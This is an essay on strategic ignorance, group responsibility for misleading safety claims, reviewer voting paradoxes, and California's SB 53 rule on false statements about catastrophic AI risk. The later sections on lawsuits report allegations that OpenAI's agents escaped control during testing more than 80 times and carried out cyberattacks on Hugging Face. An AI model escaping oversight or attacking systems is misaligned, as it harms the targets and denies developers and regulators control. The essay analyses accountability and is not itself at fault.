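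Some people avoid knowledge even when it is free and easy to get. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, students could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. The researchers then hid the stranger's payoffs, so that the $6 option might be good or bad for the stranger, and let students reveal them by clicking a button. Nearly half didn't click. In the cases where the $6 option did hurt the stranger, fewer than four in ten students chose the equal split. Both the groups and the stakes were small.

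The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term "strategic ignorance" for the ways organisations and powerful people benefit from not knowing things, for example by denying liability afterwards. This doesn't require a conspiracy. Employees learn which subjects their manager prefers to discuss by telephone, and a company's lawyers may advise against putting a concern in writing, so the chief executive can later say truthfully that no document warned her.

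Whether such a person is to blame depends on what she suspected and what she stood to lose by asking. Isserow and Klein argue that people whose moral judgements others rely on have a greater responsibility to get things right, and that those who lack the necessary knowledge ought to have backed down. By the same reasoning, someone who assures the public that a product is safe should have asked more questions than someone who only works on it.

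### The people who set the incentives

People who set targets and decide promotions have a weaker claim to ignorance, because if they know that nobody can meet a target honestly, they know that some reports are false, even if they can't tell which. An Army superior who had seen that the required training did not fit into the available days, but still demanded reports of 100%, knew that some of those reports would be false.

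But incentives are usually the work of many people too. Each training requirement may have come from a different office with a good reason for it, and perhaps nobody added them up. In science, the members of hiring committees that count publications got their own jobs that way. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson argued for making particular people responsible for how an organisation is set up. If a named official must add up the training requirements each year, that official is partly to blame for the next false report.

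Blaming someone for a bad incentive seems fairest once they know what it does and have the power to change it. Holden Karnofsky noticed that Anthropic's old policy pressured staff to find the company's models harmless, and he led the effort to rewrite it. Critics may dislike the new policy, but they can't accuse him of ignoring the pressure.

### Three reviewers, two questions

A group can also reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, even if they all say what they think. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied this problem, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges.

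Suppose a company will declare a model safe if its tests were adequate and if the model crossed no danger threshold. Three reviewers vote:

| Reviewer | The tests were adequate | No threshold was crossed | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company declares the model safe if it counts the votes on each question and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it counts the votes in the last column. If there are three conditions and each reviewer rejects a different one, every condition passes by two votes to one, although all three reviewers think the model is unsafe.

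In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining members' views can accept any consistent set of individual views, treat all members equally, decide every question in the same way and always produce complete and consistent group judgements. A group has to give up at least one of these requirements, for instance by letting its votes on some questions override its votes on others.

Voting on the conditions is always at least as lenient as voting on the conclusion, because any majority that accepts the conclusion also accepts each condition. Voting on the conditions can therefore cause misrepresentation in one direction, towards acceptance, even if every reviewer is honest.

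Voting on the conditions can still be reasonable, though. Suppose each reviewer answers each question correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the tests were adequate and the model crossed no threshold, the reviewers clear it 61% of the time by voting on the conditions and just under half the time by voting on the conclusion. If the tests were adequate but the model did cross a threshold, they wrongly clear it 17% of the time by voting on the conditions and 11% of the time by voting on the conclusion. A company that fears missing a dangerous model more than delaying a safe one should vote on the conclusion.

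The company could avoid misleading anyone by publishing the table. If it publishes only the word "safe", readers will assume that most of its reviewers thought so. None of the reviewers is to blame for that. The person who wrote the announcement may be to blame if he saw the votes. Whoever chose the voting rule may be too, especially if they chose it after learning what the reviewers thought.

### Can the organisation be the hypocrite?

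Pettit would hold the group itself responsible in cases like this. A group that keeps its judgements consistent over time may have to hold views that most of its members don't share, and he thinks such a group can be an agent in its own right. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he argued that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand what is at stake and has control over what it does. He also warned that if only individuals could be responsible, people could arrange their affairs so that serious harm was nobody's fault.

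Jennifer Lackey, who holds that a group can lie without any member lying, gives a more demanding account of what a group believes. Roughly, a significant share of the members who matter must believe it, and their reasons must fit together. Only reviewer A believes that the model is safe, so on this account the board probably does not believe that it is safe. The board does not believe that the model is unsafe either, because B and C both think so but for conflicting reasons. B thinks that a threshold was crossed, which C denies, and C thinks that the tests were inadequate, which B denies. The board would therefore be announcing something that it has no settled belief about. This would not be a lie, because a lie requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false and to intend to deceive.

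Lackey developed her account partly with tobacco companies in mind. On a rival theory, a group believes whatever its members agree to treat as its view. A tobacco company's directors could then turn the lie that smoking is harmless into a sincere statement by agreeing, for commercial reasons, to treat it as the company's view. Lackey thinks any good theory must still count the statement as a lie. Her argument makes it harder for an organisation to escape blame by adopting an official position.

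In *Legal Hypocrisy*, Ekow Yankah argues that an institution is hypocritical if it betrays the values it avows, even without deception. He thinks this does a particular kind of harm, because the attractive words hide the injury and make it harder for victims to call the institution to account. For example, a resident who complains about a factory with an award-winning safety programme must first convince people that the factory can be unsafe despite the award.

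Other philosophers think only people can be morally responsible. Manuel Velasquez argues that a corporation's acts begin in the minds and bodies of its members, and that it has no intentions of its own. Blaming the corporation may let guilty individuals off and punish innocent shareholders and staff. Isserow and Klein's definition of hypocrisy, which rests on moral authority, is also about people.

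Isserow and Klein's account extends to organisations fairly easily. People gain moral authority partly by praising, criticising and advising others, because listeners assume speakers will live by what they say. A company that publishes safety standards for a whole industry, and warns politicians about careless rivals, gains standing, and can lose it, in much the same way. Isserow and Klein also note that speakers can weaken their claim to authority with a preface such as "do as I say and not as I do". A company could likewise say at the top of its safety policy that it does not yet comply.

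The charge of hypocrisy fits less well where everybody exaggerates and nobody minds. Carey discusses a job applicant who overstates his good character on a CV because he expects others to do the same, and who would not blame them for it. He concedes that this is at best an atypical case of hypocrisy. But he points out that many people's false claims about their own conduct can together distort everyone's idea of what morality demands. An officer who believes that every other unit finished its training will misjudge both the requirement and himself, whether or not anyone is a hypocrite.

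For many purposes it makes little difference whether the organisation is literally a hypocrite. A court can fine a company or order it to change without deciding whether it has a mind. The question does matter if people assume that blaming the company clears its managers. Pettit himself holds that a group's responsibility adds to that of its members rather than replacing it.

### California's rule on false statements

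Whether a statement was innocent is now a legal question for AI developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a rule on statements about catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that an advanced model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety framework. Because the rule covers misleading statements as well as false ones, a company could break it with a report in which every sentence is true. The rule would not normally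 cover an inflated score on a mathematics benchmark.

The rule exempts a statement only if the speaker made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". It does not protect a spokesperson who says something absurd that she sincerely believes, or one who says something plausible that she knows is untrue.

Structural misrepresentation often consists of steps that are each honest and reasonable, so it could occur without anyone being to blame. Suppose ten teams at a company test models, and each team leader is 90% sure that monitoring covered all of that team's tests. Each tells the press office that it did, and the press office announces that the company monitors all its tests. If the teams' errors are independent, the announcement has only about a 35% chance of being true (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Yet each team leader had good grounds for the answer, and the press office had confirmation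 from all ten.

The section does not say whose circumstances count, so a court would have to decide. The announcement would look reasonable given what the press officer knew, but it might not given what the company could have learned by checking. American courts have disagreed about similar questions. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. In securities fraud cases, several courts have instead looked for one official who made or approved the statement and had a guilty state of mind.

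An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the exception among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Other changes removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exception matters more without the audits, because an auditor's warning would have made it much harder for a company to call a false statement reasonable afterwards. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticises the law for having no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments.

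There is still a good case for the exception. Suppose a careful company publishes a risk report with 100 material statements, each with a 3% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is about 95%. If every error brought a penalty, the company would have a reason to publish as little as the law allowed, and the companies that said the most about danger would face the greatest legal risk.

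In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, readers debated whether even the existing rule might have this effect. One thought it was worthwhile to penalise false statements made in bad faith, as long as companies had to say enough about catastrophic risk. When someone remarked that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, another person replied that an incentive can always become stronger.

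In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA within ten days can normally avoid a fine or a suspension. The aim is to learn about mistakes that pilots would otherwise hide. The pilot has to come forward to get this protection, whereas a company can rely on SB 53's exception even after somebody else has discovered that its statement was false.

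Legislators could narrow the gap without punishing honest mistakes. Since 2002 the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify personally that their financial reports are accurate and that they have set up controls to bring important information to them. An AI law could require similar certificates for safety reports. An executive who had signed one could not easily defend a false statement by saying that nobody had told her.

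The law currently relies partly on employees. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, they can report a large developer they believe has made materially false or misleading statements about its framework. That could help when somebody in the company knows what a public report left out, but not in the example of the ten teams, where nobody knows the announcement is false.

### Complaints and lawsuits

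Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue over false statements, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

The first prominent complaint came in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex with disputed safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread its framework. The ambiguity OpenAI sees in the framework helps the company under the exception, because a statement is easier to defend as reasonable if the framework has two plausible meanings. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but the section on false statements has no such rule for safety frameworks.

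California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

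The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a statute on public nuisance, and does not cite SB 53. This may be a sensible choice. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can show that a business practice was fraudulent by showing that it was likely to deceive the public, without proving that anyone intended to. That is close to the definition of misrepresentation used here. (The law also allows the state to rely on breaches of other statutes, so the front page does not rule out an argument based on SB 53.)

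In its complaint, the state says that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Only someone who has seen a sign can ignore it, so "ignored or missed" leaves open whether OpenAI knew its assurances were false or sincerely believed them. Elsewhere the state goes further and says that OpenAI "knowingly" developed the models without adequate safeguards. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

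The complaint blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth". It names two OpenAI organisations and no individuals, although it adds "Does 1-100", the usual placeholder in California for defendants whom the state may identify later. By contrast, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June over ChatGPT's safety for users, names Sam Altman as a defendant alongside the company. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes the Attorney General as saying that Altman and ChatGPT "have chosen the AI race over the safety and security of kids".

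The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. If every laboratory has the same problem, the industry's incentives are a more likely cause than one company's character. But that does not answer the charge of deception, because a company that knows it shares a problem with its rivals can say so when it describes its safeguards.

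These are allegations, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that Bonta's office does not claim to know the full scope of the problem and says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The records the state is seeking could show who approved the statements about testing and what those people had read.

### An identified deceiver

The case of Nate, an American shopping app, is much simpler. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors after telling them that artificial intelligence completed customers' purchases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. They alleged that the rate of automation was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. If the charges are correct, one man knew the facts, told investors something else and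 benefited from it. None of the premises in the argument for innocence would help him. The case would also fail the three-part test, because an honest new chief executive could have ended the deception by telling investors the truth.

In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission issued an order against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The commission found that Presto had claimed its system eliminated the need for human order-taking, when most orders needed human help. It charged no individuals. It also imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's finances and cooperation. The provision it used on misleading statements requires only negligence, so the commission did not have to show that anyone at Presto had meant to deceive.
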